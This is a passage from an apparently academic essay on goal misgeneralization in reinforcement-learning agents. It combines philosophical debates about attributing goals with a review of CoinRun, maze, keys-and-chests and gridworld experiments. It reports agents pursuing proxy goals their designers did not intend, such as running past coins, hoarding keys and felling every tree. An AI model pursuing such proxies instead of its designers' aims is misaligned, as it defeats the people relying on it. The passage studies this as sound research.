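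Rajcic and Søgaard also describe a harder case, in which a mouse learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They take this to show that an agent's surroundings partly define its goal, which need not be fully encoded inside it. Suppose someone puts a yellow sponge in the grid and the mouse runs to it. An evaluator who thinks the mouse wants cheese will conclude that it mistook the sponge for cheese, while one who thinks it wants yellow things will conclude that it competently pursued the wrong goal.

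### Grue and privileged features

Some descriptions seem worse than others, and Nelson Goodman's 1955 book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* contains the classic example. A thing is "grue" if somebody examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two make conflicting predictions about emeralds first examined after the date. We can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, otherwise green) would have to mention the date to define "green".

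A term like "grue" is easy to construct for CoinRun. Let the "endcoin" be the coin in any level where the coin lies at the right-hand end, and the end wall in every other level. An agent that always runs to the end has pursued endcoins throughout training and testing. An evaluator who treated "endcoin" as a basic word would report that this agent generalized perfectly and that an agent that stopped for a coin halfway through a level had changed its goal. Nothing that happened in training counts against this report, so the only reason to reject it is the belief that the designers meant coins rather than endcoins.

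Goodman's answer was that "green" is entrenched, meaning that people have long used it in predictions that came true. Entrenchment works quite well for identifying what designers intend, because they speak a language in which "coin" is entrenched and "endcoin" isn't. It is less useful for identifying what an agent pursues, because a network that plays CoinRun has no history of using either word.

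David Lewis wanted a standard that depended less on human habit. In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), he argued that a small minority of properties are natural. Things that share a natural property really resemble each other, and the property helps to explain what they do. Lewis expected physics to discover the perfectly natural properties, such as mass and charge, and he ranked other properties by how long their definitions in those terms would be. He applied this to desires, arguing that an interpreter should, for example, take people to want a long life, rather than a long life if they were born from Tuesday to Sunday and a life lasting an even number of weeks if they were born on a Monday.

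Lewis's standard rules out endcoins, but it does little to decide between "coin" and "right-hand end", which are both ordinary features. If anything, the end of the level is more natural, since it is defined by position, whereas a coin is a picture that players treat as a prize. Naturalness also cannot show what the designers wanted, because people often want unnatural things.

In "The Problem of Variable Choice" (2016), James Woodward, who works on causal explanation, looks for standards that a working scientist could apply. He favours variables that someone could manipulate separately and with definite results. Total cholesterol is a well-known bad choice because it adds together two kinds of cholesterol with different relations to heart disease, so the effect of raising the total depends on which kind goes up. "Reached the target" is a similarly bad variable for CoinRun because it combines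 touching the coin with reaching the end of the level, which a level designer can separate. Kenton and colleagues similarly advise modellers to make clear how each variable can be measured and changed, and to choose variables so that no value of one rules out a value of another. These standards give an evaluator a good reason to split a feature in two. The split is needed to ask which of the two the agent is pursuing, but the standards don't answer that question.

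John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has conjectured that learning systems will find the good features by themselves. His "natural abstraction hypothesis", which he set out in online posts around 2021, starts from the observation that most details of a physical system make no difference far away. For example, the molecules of a gas affect distant objects almost entirely through a few quantities such as temperature and pressure. Wentworth proposes that human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that very different learners will converge on roughly the same ones. If he is right, an agent's concepts will mostly have counterparts in ours, and a fairly short list of candidate goals will contain the true one. Experiments on trained networks can provide evidence for or against this hypothesis. But even if it is true, a network could learn natural features and still pursue the wall instead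 of the coin, as happened in CoinRun. While the coin always lies beside the end wall, the position of one reveals the position of the other, so a learner needs only one summary for both.

### Counting the errors in a goal

People who agree that an agent's goal is wrong may still disagree about how wrong it is. In the 1970s, the philosopher of science David Miller devised an example that suggests the answer can depend entirely on vocabulary. He was objecting to the logician Pavel Tichý's proposal for measuring truthlikeness, which is how close a false theory is to the truth. Tichý had proposed, roughly, to count the theory's mistakes. Raclavský sets out Miller's objection in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude* in order to answer it.

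Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. According to Theory A it is cold, rainy and windy, which is one mistake. According to Theory B it is cold, dry and still, which is three. Miller then calls weather "Minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and "Arizonan" if it is both hot and windy or neither. In these terms, the actual weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan.

| | Hot | Rainy | Windy | Minnesotan | Arizonan | Mistakes about hot, rainy, windy | Mistakes about hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan |
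|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Theory A | no | yes | yes | no | no | 1 | 3 |
| Theory B | no | no | no | yes | yes | 3 | 1 |

Theory A is nearer the truth in the ordinary vocabulary, and theory B is nearer in the new one. Neither vocabulary is logically more basic, since someone who started with the new words could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan".

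The same can happen with goals. In a hypothetical game, every object is gold or silver, round or square, and on the left or the right. The designers want the agent to fetch gold, round objects on the right. Agent P has learned to fetch silver, round objects on the right, so its goal has one feature wrong. Agent Q has learned to fetch silver, square objects on the left, so its goal has all three wrong. But the objects can also be described by colour and two other features. An object is "matched" if it is gold if and only if it is round, and "paired" if it is gold if and only if it is on the right. In these terms, the designers want gold, matched, paired objects. P fetches silver, unmatched, unpaired objects and so gets all three features wrong, while Q fetches silver, matched, paired objects and gets only the colour wrong.

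An evaluator who calls P's goal "almost right" therefore has to defend the vocabulary as well as the count. Both agents have the wrong goal in any vocabulary, because translation never makes two different goals identical. The reward they lose doesn't depend on the vocabulary either, since P and Q each fetch something worthless in a level with all eight kinds of object. An evaluator can also remove an agent's favourite kind of object and see what it takes instead, much as Brown and Young recorded preferences between pairs of objects. If P then prefers gold, round objects to silver, square ones, that is a fact about P however the objects are described.

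Tichý and his defenders have two main replies to Miller. Raclavský argues that one should count mistakes in what theories mean, not in their sentences, and only after putting both theories into the same conceptual system. He compares Miller to someone who insists that a distance must be the same number in metres and in yards. The comparison fails because metres and yards always agree about which of two guesses is closer, while Miller's two vocabularies can disagree.

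In a bolder reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs, Tichý denies that the vocabularies are equivalent. Each vocabulary generates a space of eight possibilities, in which two possibilities are neighbours if they differ in only one condition. Theory A is a neighbour of the truth in the ordinary space, but in the other space its supposed translation differs from the truth in all three conditions. If a possibility's neighbours are part of what makes it that possibility, the translation is faulty and the contradiction disappears. This reply has consequences that are hard to accept. Classical mechanics with mass and position as its basic terms would not be about the same possibilities as classical mechanics with mass and momentum. Two groups of forecasters could also make corresponding conjectures from corresponding evidence, yet one group would be close to the truth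 and the other far from it.

Realists reply, in Lewis's spirit, that only some vocabularies "carve reality at the joints" and that mistakes count only in those. The encyclopedia raises the worry that nobody knows which vocabularies these are, and suggests spreading probability over the candidates according to evidence, such as which properties enter into causal relations. Woodward's standard suggests how this might work. A heater can make a place hot without affecting the rain or the wind, but this also changes whether the place is Minnesotan and whether it is Arizonan. In a game, an evaluator can often see from the code which features can be changed separately. Colour, shape and position are usually separate settings, and "matched" is not. This is a decent argument for counting mistakes in the ordinary vocabulary, although the features a programmer can set separately need not be those a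 network uses.

The encyclopedia also describes Peter Gärdenfors's proposal that a genuine property occupies a convex region of a space, so that anything between two things with the property also has it. But which things lie between others depends on the conditions that generated the space, so "Minnesotan" occupies a convex region in its own space just as "rainy" does in the ordinary one.

### Dennett's test of prediction

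Dennett's approach, the intentional stance, is to treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. He held that if this works reliably and nothing simpler works as well, the system really does have those beliefs and desires, and there is no deeper fact to look for. He did not think every object qualifies. In his 1981 essay "True Believers", he imagined crediting a lectern with the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilized world and the desire to remain there. This predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we could already predict that without crediting it with beliefs or desires.

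Whether one description works as well as another is partly a matter of choice. In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett accepted that two observers might see different patterns in the same data because one tolerates more error in return for a simpler description. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) illustrates this trade-off with a gas in two chambers and a demon that opens a door only to molecules going from right to left. An observer who leaves out the demon sees the gas collect on the left from any starting arrangement, and can predict this by supposing that the gas wants to shrink. If the demon stops working two days a week, the predictions fail on those days, and the observer has to decide whether the simple description is still worth using. An observer who includes the demon in the system can predict the gas's behavior without supposing that it wants anything.

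On Dennett's view, the CoinRun agent has the goal of reaching the end if that description predicts its moves in new levels better than other descriptions do. One alternative is to describe the agent as a random rightward reflex. Such a reflex took the coin almost as often as a trained agent did, so the goal description is justified only if it better predicts how the agent gets past obstacles.

A second kind of rival description keeps the intended goal and adds a false belief. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, interpret a system by pairing a goal with an environment that the system supposedly believes it is in. They prove that every deterministic policy is the single best policy for some such pair. In one pair that is always available, the system believes that any departure from what it actually does would ruin its chances for ever. McGregor and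 colleagues doubt that this would often be a fruitful explanation, but concede that their theory cannot yet rank one attribution above another. The CoinRun agent's behaviour fits both "wants to reach the end" and "wants the coin and believes that coins are always at the end". These descriptions predict different behaviour only if something could correct the belief. An agent that found no coin at the end and went back to look for it would support the second description. If the agent never went back, whatever it experienced, the belief would add nothing to the predictions, and Dennett's test would favour the simpler account.

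Prediction also tends to favour nearby goals. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect a target only through certain intermediate variables, their measure of goal-directedness is at least as high for the intermediate variables as for the target. A mouse counts as at least as strongly directed towards a particular arrangement of mouse and cheese as towards the payoff it brings. An evaluator who simply picks the best-scoring description therefore has no grounds to conclude from one set of situations that the mouse has only the more distant goal.

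Calling a goal *wrong* requires a further standard, which Dennett said comes from how the system is used. In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987), he described a drinks machine built to accept American quarters that also accepts Panamanian quarter-balboas. In the United States, it makes a mistake when it accepts a balboa. If someone ships the unchanged machine to Panama because it accepts balboas, accepting one is correct there, and accepting an American quarter is the mistake. Likewise, if a studio wanted a character that runs to the end of every level, it could buy the CoinRun agent unaltered, and the agent would then have the right goal.

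### The frog and the pellet

Philosophers of mind have argued since the 1980s about a similar problem in frogs. Cells in a frog's eye respond to small, dark, moving things, which the frog then snaps at. In a pond these are mostly flies, but the frog will also snap at a pellet flicked past it. Either it has mistaken the pellet for a fly, or it has correctly detected a small, dark, moving thing that happened not to be food.

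Ruth Millikan works out what the frog's visual signal means from what uses it. The snap and the stomach served their function for the frog's ancestors only when the thing in front of them was food, so for Millikan the signal means food, and a frog that swallows a pellet is in error. Karen Neander starts from what the visual system responds to. Natural selection favoured the system because it helped frogs feed, but it does this by detecting things that are small, dark and moving. For Neander the signal therefore means something small, dark and moving, and a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet has seen correctly.

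Jerry Fodor doubted that natural selection could settle which description is right. In the frogs' pond, flies and small dark moving things were the same things, and selection favors a frog for what it eats, "not what description" it eats it under. He asked instead whether the link between flies and the snap depends on the link between small dark moving things and the snap, or the other way around. Flies set off the snap only because they are small, dark and moving, whereas small dark moving things would set it off even if they weren't flies. So he too concluded that the snap is aimed at small dark things.

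Fred Dretske raised the difficulty with bacteria that carry tiny magnets. The magnets point them towards magnetic north, which takes them down and away from oxygen that would harm them, but a bar magnet can lead them the wrong way. He thought the question stays open for a creature this simple, but not for one that can learn new signs of the same thing. If an animal learns to recognize food by sight, then by smell, then by a sound that precedes feeding, food is the only thing all these signals have in common.

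None of these philosophers was writing about trained networks, but their answers also apply to them, with training in place of natural selection. In CoinRun, the algorithm strengthened whatever led to reward, and reward came from touching the coin. On Millikan's account, the network's function is to get coins, so when it runs past one, it has the right goal but is mistaken about where the coin is. On Neander's account, the network responds accurately to the end of the level, which makes it a competent agent with a goal its designers did not intend. Fodor's test gives the same result as Neander's account if the agent still runs to the end when there is no coin there. On Dretske's account, the verdict would depend largely on whether the agent could learn to find coins by new signs.

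Millikan's and Neander's followers could agree about every move the agent will ever make and still disagree about whether it has the wrong goal or is mistaken about the coin. The difference between these two descriptions is only one of labelling, but it changes whether the behavior counts as goal misgeneralization. An evaluator who wants to avoid the dispute can report what both sides accept, which is that training rewarded taking coins, that the network responds to the end of the level, and that the coin and the end of the level were in different places during the test.

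### States that depend on goals

All of these arguments start with a description of the environment's states and then turn to what the agent wants. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) propose instead that an agent's goal determines how it divides its experience into states. They take the idea from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that people group different objects as cups because they all serve the purpose of drinking.

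In Amir and colleagues' theory, an experience is a sequence of actions and observations, and a goal is a ranking of probability distributions over experiences. Distributions that the goal ranks equally belong to one "telic state", from the Greek *telos*, an end. For example, suppose someone can walk from home to a park by six routes. If the walker only wants to reach the park, all six belong to one state. If the walker also wants coffee, the routes that pass a café form one state and the rest form another, even though the streets are the same. Amir and colleagues present the theory mainly as an account of how people and animals learn, and they call several of its predictions about the brain speculative.

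When the theory is applied to goal misgeneralization, whether there is a distribution shift depends on a goal. For someone who wants coins, a level with its coin halfway along is a new kind of situation that calls for a different run. The test contains nothing new for an agent that wants only to reach the end, because a run to the end belongs to the same telic state wherever the coin is. The evaluator notices a shift because they have sorted the levels by the designers' goal.

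This could make the procedure circular, since an evaluator needs states to infer a goal and, on this theory, a goal to define the states. But Amir and colleagues build telic states from sequences of actions and observations, which they do not derive from any goal. In CoinRun, the observations are the images the network receives and the actions are the moves it makes. An evaluator can record these before deciding what counts as a coin, an end or a success, and can then check whether the agent treats alike two levels that the designers would tell apart.

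## Game and gridworld experiments: which rival goals were tested

Experimenters compare two candidate goals by building levels where the goals require different moves. The first experiments on goal misgeneralization, published in 2022, all compared the intended goal with the one the experimenters suspected the agent had learned. Few also compared the suspected goal with other unintended goals that would explain the same behaviour. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples are good evidence that it can happen but poor evidence of how often it does.

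### CoinRun and the permeable wall

Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, each with a wall at the right-hand end beside the coin. Running to the end therefore fits two goals, "move right" and "move to the wall". To separate them, they made the end wall permeable. An agent with the second goal should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. The agent reached the wall 114 times and carried on through it every time. If those 114 runs are a fair sample, the true rate of stopping is very probably below 3 per cent.

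The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the agent as ignoring the coin and going to the coin's "original location". The test also counts against this description, which differs from "move right" because an agent heading for the coin's old location would have stopped short of the wall.

The character always starts at the far left, so all 114 passages also fit the goal "get as far as possible from the start" and a reflex of pressing right and jumping over obstacles. In a mirrored level, with the start on the right and the coin on the left, an agent with the goal "move right" would press against the nearest wall, while one with the goal "get far from the start" would go left. Neither of the 2022 papers reports such a test.

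A more serious rival explanation is that the agent wants the coin but can't get to it. Shah and colleagues found some evidence against this in their own version of the experiment, where they averaged over ten training runs and tested each agent on 1,000 episodes. When they made the coin invisible, the agent earned almost the same reward, so it had probably been hitting the coin by accident on its way to the end. Langosco and colleagues calculated a similar baseline for an agent that couldn't see the coin, and their agents missed the coin less often than that baseline, so the coin may have attracted them slightly. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the groups used different training algorithms and only Shah and colleagues' network had a memory.

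An agent that tried to get the coin but always failed would also score the same with the coin invisible. Armstrong and colleagues describe a level that makes this explanation unlikely. Their standard agent jumps repeatedly against the right-hand wall while the coin lies on the floor behind the agent, within reach without a difficult jump. In the same situation, an agent they had trained further with a reward for taking coins went back and took it. The further training lasted 100,000 steps, one two-thousandth of the usual 200 million, so the standard agent seems to have been close to having the skill already. Shah and colleagues' definition of capability requires this kind of evidence. However, this is only one level, and the retrained agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of all test levels.

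### Different goals in the actor and the critic

The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained combine an actor, which chooses the moves, with a critic, which estimates future reward to help the training algorithm improve the actor. The researchers compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a visible coin and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In levels with a permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the character was just left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training, but the actor still moved on to the right.

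An evaluator who judges by the agent's moves will attribute the goal "move right", while one who judges by the critic's estimates will attribute "get to the wall", or perhaps "get to where the coin used to be". The wording in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* fits the critic's estimates better than the actor's moves. The designers intended none of these goals, so both evaluators would find goal misgeneralization. They would predict different behavior, however, because a program that chose its moves by the critic's estimates would stay at the wall. After training, the actor alone chooses the moves, so they are the better guide to what the trained agent will do.

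It is also debatable whether the critic's estimates reveal a goal. In training, reward always followed when the character got near the end wall, so a high estimate there was correct. After the coin moved, the same estimate was wrong. An evaluator could report that the actor has the wrong goal and the critic makes a factual error, which would fit the measurements as well as reporting that both have wrong goals. Langosco and colleagues instead describe two proxies, and call the actor's "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

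### Moving the coin and the cheese in training

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. When just 2 per cent of the training levels were like this, agents went for the coin far more reliably in the test, and a larger share helped further. Shah and colleagues placed the training coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and their agents still coped with coins anywhere in the test.

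These results show that a small amount of training on levels that distinguish the rival goals can be enough for an agent to learn to fetch the coin. They are weaker evidence about the original agents, because a new agent was trained from scratch for each share of levels with randomly placed coins. An agent that learns to fetch coins from these varied levels doesn't show what an agent trained without them was pursuing.

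Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on mazes with cheese always in the upper right-hand corner, then tested it with the cheese placed at random. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner. They repeated the training with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, increasing the region's size in stages from 1 to 16. As the region grew, the agents got better at reaching cheese anywhere in the maze, but they continued to use location as a guide until the region was quite large. If an evaluator considers only "corner" and "cheese" as possible goals, either verdict is partly wrong for agents trained at intermediate sizes.

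A plausible rival is that these agents wanted the cheese and went to look where it usually was, since going to the corner first is a sensible way to search for cheese you can't see. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later ruled this out in a maze where the agent's input marks the cheese's position, so it has no need to search. Their agents also went to the corner when they had seldom or never met cheese elsewhere in training. Another possible description of the original maze agent's goal is "go up and to the right", but the experimenters had no test for it like the permeable wall.

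### Keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues built a third kind of maze with keys and chests. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening one uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. The experimenters attribute to the agent the goal of collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

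How bad this is depends on how the designers word their goal. An agent that gathers every key before opening the last chest has done what they wanted if the goal was to open all the chests, but it has wasted time if the goal was to open them quickly. The training algorithm did favour speed, but only slightly. Each step of delay reduced the value of a reward by 0.1 per cent, so a 50-step detour reduces the value of the reward for one chest by only about 5 per cent. Occasionally, the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures in the top right-hand corner of the screen that show the keys it already holds, while chests stayed shut. That is a failure on either wording, but it may be partly a failure of perception, because the pictures are also useless to an agent whose goal is to collect keys.

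Langosco and colleagues' explanation for the behaviour makes rival descriptions plausible. Keys were scarce in training, each could open a chest, and picking up any key within reach was nearly always right. The agent may value keys only for opening chests and overestimate how many it will need. Or it may have a habit of heading for any key it sees, which suited the training levels but doesn't suit the new ones.

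The experimenters varied the ratio of keys to chests, and all three descriptions predict too much key-collecting when keys are plentiful. A fork in the maze would help to distinguish them. Suppose the agent holds one key and can go left to a chest or right to another key, but a door shuts behind it, so it can reach only one. An agent that values keys only as a means to open chests should take the chest, because even in its training levels a second key was worth no more than one later chest. If it takes the key, a second fork could offer one key nearby on the left and two keys farther away on the right. An agent with a habit of going to the nearest visible key would go left, while one with a goal of owning as many keys as possible would go right.

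Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt this environment with 3 keys and 10 chests in one kind of level and 10 keys and 3 chests in the other, so an agent can open at most three chests in either. They found the proxy goal hard to define. One of their suggestions is a reward of 1 − η for each key and η for each chest, where η is any number between 0 and 1. Each value of η defines a different goal, from almost pure key-collecting at low values to almost pure chest-opening at high values. They instead measured the average number of keys the agent was carrying, because they considered more than three too many. A high average is a reasonable sign of over-collecting, but a habit and a goal would both produce it.

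### Shields, trees and a misleading partner

Shah and colleagues' monster gridworld is 14 squares by 14, and each episode starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains 1 for an apple and loses 1 if a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The best policy is to focus on shields while monsters remain and on apples afterward.

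The experimenters trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested all of them for 200 steps. They trained ten agents at each episode length, dropped the best and the worst, and ran each of the rest 100 times. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, but later, trained agents have often destroyed them all. The agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and ended up with more shields and fewer apples than those trained on 200-step episodes. The agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random.

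Shah and colleagues say the short-trained agents' goal is to collect apples and shields, but they describe the possible goals as a spectrum. At one end, the agent prefers shields only while monsters are present, as the designers intended, and at the other it always prefers them. The agents they tested fell in between. The environment doesn't determine how many surplus shields make a goal wrong, so an evaluator who wants a yes-or-no verdict has to choose a threshold.

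A rival description is that the agent collects shields as a precaution. Because its training episodes were short, it had little experience of the time after the monsters were gone, and so little reason to learn that they don't come back. The agent can carry at most ten shields, and its input includes the number it has. A test could therefore give it ten shields and offer it a choice between an apple and another shield. If it were only taking precautions, it should choose the apple. Shah and colleagues report the totals of shields and apples collected over time, which don't show whether the agent was only taking precautions.

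The example also shows that a description of an environment can leave out a distribution shift. The grid, the rules and the starting objects are the same in training and in the test, and only the length of the episode changes. To see what is new for the agent, an evaluator has to add the feature "are any monsters left?" The agent creates the new situation itself by destroying the monsters.

Shah and colleagues go further in the tree gridworld, where training never stops and nobody resets the environment. The agent gains 1 for each tree it chops down on a 10-by-10 grid that starts with ten trees. If *n* trees are standing and *n* is less than ten, the probability that a new one grows in the next step is

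r = max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + *n*) / log 11)

The chance that a new tree grows is about 29 per cent with nine trees, about 9 per cent with one, and one in a million with none. So the agent does best in the long run if it chops less when trees are scarce.

At first the agent moved at random and chopped few trees. As it improved, its reward rose and the number of trees fell, until it had cut down the last tree in most of the 256 copies of the environment. It then earned almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learned to stop chopping when six or fewer trees were standing, and the number of trees settled between six and nine. When the experimenters set the minimum growth rate to zero, the trees died out permanently.

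Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization by counting only the agent's experience up to just before the collapse as training. Until then, the agent had chopped too slowly to run short of trees, so chopping faster had always earned more reward. That experience fitted both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible", and the agent then acted on the second. An evaluator who counts the whole run as training has no test setting, and will see an agent partway through learning a difficult task that it eventually masters. The agent's moves are the same in both accounts, so the verdict depends on where the evaluator draws the boundary between training and test.

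The experimenters measured how strongly the policy sought trees at each stage by placing it among a set number of trees that grew back immediately. Around the time of the collapse, it still sought trees when only one to three were left. This shows that the policy didn't hold back, but not whether the agent's goal was speed or whether it was trying to get as much reward as possible and hadn't learned how trees grow. The slow recovery may not indicate a wrong goal either, because an agent with no trees has almost nothing to learn from. Restocking the trees after each collapse would be a fairer test. If the agent became careful after a few collapses, lack of experience would be the better explanation.

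The agent that followed a partner in the wrong order came from an earlier project and was not designed to fail. Its task was to visit five coloured spheres in the correct order in a world 32 metres square. Shah and colleagues ran it 100 times with each kind of partner, including an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. They describe the agent's goal as imitating the demonstration. It received no reward for following the partner, although the original designers had also trained its network to predict the partner's position.

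The agent's inputs included the penalties. In training, however, the partner always went the right way, so whenever the agent was penalised with the partner present, it was because the agent had strayed. An agent that had learned this would respond to a penalty by following the partner more closely. The behaviour therefore fits an agent that wants to visit the spheres in the right order and trusts the partner completely about as well as it fits an agent that wants to follow the partner.

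The test also left open a simpler question, whether the agent wanted only to follow its partner or trusted the demonstration. In training, the partner sometimes vanished partway through and the agent continued in the order it had seen, but in the test the partner always stayed. If the anti-expert had vanished halfway, an agent that wanted only to follow would have had nobody to follow, while an agent that trusted the demonstration would have kept visiting spheres in the wrong order.

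### Choosing between learned rewards

Later researchers have tried to deal with the ambiguity during training, before anyone judges the finished agent. Armstrong and colleagues obtained two candidate rewards, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. To do this, they let the agent explore 50 CoinRun levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly to the right, and saved the images from the first 50 steps of each level. A proprietary algorithm then compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded situations from ordinary training.

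The algorithm finds the rival goals itself, so the designers don't have to think of "reach the end" in advance. But it has to find the right ones. If it had produced "reach the end" and "reach the wall", a person choosing between them would have had no good option, and averaging the two would not have helped. The person chooses by looking at a high-scoring image for each reward function, and the same image can fit more than one goal. An image of a character touching a coin in the middle of a level would naturally convey "get the coin", but it would fit "get to the middle" equally well. The one reported success is in an environment where everybody already knew which two goals to look for.

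### Minimax regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues take a different approach, and train the agent more often on the levels where it does badly. They measure this by regret, the difference between what a policy π earns on a level θ and what the best policy would earn there:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here V is the expected reward, with later rewards counting for less. Ordinary training maximizes the average of V over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax regret training looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over all mixes of levels. In practice, a second program called the adversary searches for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on those. If a mouse always heads for the corner, its regret is high whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary supplies more levels like that until the mouse learns to go to the cheese.

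Suppose that in ordinary training one level in a thousand has its cheese away from the corner, and that scores run from 0 to 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.001 on average. Training is never perfect, and if it stops within 0.001 of the best possible score, it may well produce this mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever levels that distinguish the rival goals are rare enough. They also prove that a policy whose worst regret is within ε of the minimum will score within ε of the best possible on any mix of the available levels.

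The second proof does not use the proxy goal, so if its conditions hold, it also covers proxies that nobody has named, which no comparison of two goals can do. The experiments are more limited, because the experimenters needed a particular proxy to identify the distinguishing levels on which they measured success.

The experiments used three environments on 13-by-13 grids. The share of distinguishing levels in the underlying mix varied from 0.001 to 10 per cent, with 0 and 100 per cent for comparison.

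| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left-hand corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as chests | About 10% |

The 2 per cent share of distinguishing levels that sufficed in CoinRun is not enough in every environment. When the share was too low, the agents still did well on ordinary levels and earned high proxy scores on distinguishing ones, so they had kept their skills but were using them for a different goal. With the cheese in the corner, every version of minimax regret training produced agents that generalized well at a share of 1 per cent. The most successful version, which edited levels to make similar ones and was given the best possible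 score for each, did well in all three environments at every share above zero.

The method requires the best possible score, which is hard to know. For keys and chests, the experimenters found it by checking 21,600 possible orders of collection in each level. A more realistic version estimates it from the best score the agent has achieved so far. In keys and chests, that version did worse than ordinary training when the adversary could edit levels, because an agent seldom opens many chests by luck when chests are scarce, so the estimate is too low. If the underlying mix contained no distinguishing levels, the method worked only when the adversary's edits could create them.

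Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels, though they acknowledge that real reward functions may go wrong in such unusual cases. The assumption is harmless if the designers want a mouse to find cheese, but not if they put a coin at the end of a level only to mark the finish, because the adversary would move the coin around until the agent learned to chase it. Minimax regret training teaches the agent whatever goal the reward function expresses in the distinguishing levels, which the designers may never have thought about. Armstrong and colleagues' method needs no reward in the new levels, but the intended goal has to be among the candidates it produces. A person can then pick that goal. Without a person to choose, the agent can maximize the average of the candidates, which got it the coin more often than ordinary training did but less often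 than a person's choice did.

In the dish experiment, the agent's input is a stack of grids, each marking where one kind of thing is. One grid marked the cheese, and the experimenters used six identical grids for the dish to encourage the agent to pursue it. With one grid for each, even ordinary training produced fairly robust agents when distinguishing levels were rare. Both versions fit the description "a mouse, a maze, some cheese and a dish", but agents trained on them behave differently.

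### Goals missing from the list

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested agents from the corner environment on 122 levels that differed only in where the cheese was. The better-trained agents reached the cheese in more positions, but some failed in certain positions while succeeding in others. An evaluator who tried only one position could have reached either verdict on such an agent. Neither "go to the cheese" nor "go to the corner" predicts everything these agents do across the 122 levels, and a third description might predict their behavior better.

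If two goals predict different moves, a hand-built test can show which predicts the agent's moves better, as the permeable wall test did very clearly. It can't rule out a third goal that would predict them better than either. More tests leave fewer candidate goals, but each test varies only the features its designers thought to vary.

Brown and Young, who recorded which of two objects an agent reached first, avoid naming two goals in advance. They ran each agent in 100 mazes for every pair from a set of 24 objects, and also counted how often it reached neither within 200 steps, so breakdowns don't get mixed up with preferences. They then gave each object a score *s* for each agent, such that the probability of choosing A over B is

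P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*s*_B − *s*_A))

The scores were fitted to three quarters of the pairs. In 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs, they correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. That is impressive, since training had never required the agents to choose consistently between the objects in these pairs. It also means that 24 scores summarize an agent's choices quite well, whereas the description "seeks red crosses" or "seeks crosses" would lose most of the information.

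Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour, but Brown and Young used one kind of network and one training algorithm, ran each course of training once, and expect the preference for shape to reflect the kind of network. Their scores for the objects also ignore where the objects are. Over many random mazes, an agent that always went to the nearer object would choose each about half the time. The scores would be nearly equal, so the agent would appear to have no preference, even though distance would predict almost every choice.

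## Retrained and dissected agents: which features they use

An evaluator who has only watched an agent has to describe its goal using features they choose, such as "coin", "corner" or "yellow". The agent's network also groups situations by responding similarly to some and differently to others, but its groups may not match the evaluator's. Researchers have trained the same kind of agent hundreds of times and varied the tests to find out which features a network uses. They have also altered the numbers inside trained networks to see what changes.

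### A yellow gem or a red line

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The line could be anywhere, so the agent couldn't rely on location as the CoinRun agent did. When given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it took the gem in 89 per cent of 102 runs, not counting runs where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. They concluded that the agent had generalized by colour rather than shape. This is goal misgeneralization only if the designers meant it to collect lines.

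This conclusion assumes that "yellow" and "line" are the right features for describing what the agent did. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) tested that assumption in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* and found it doubtful.

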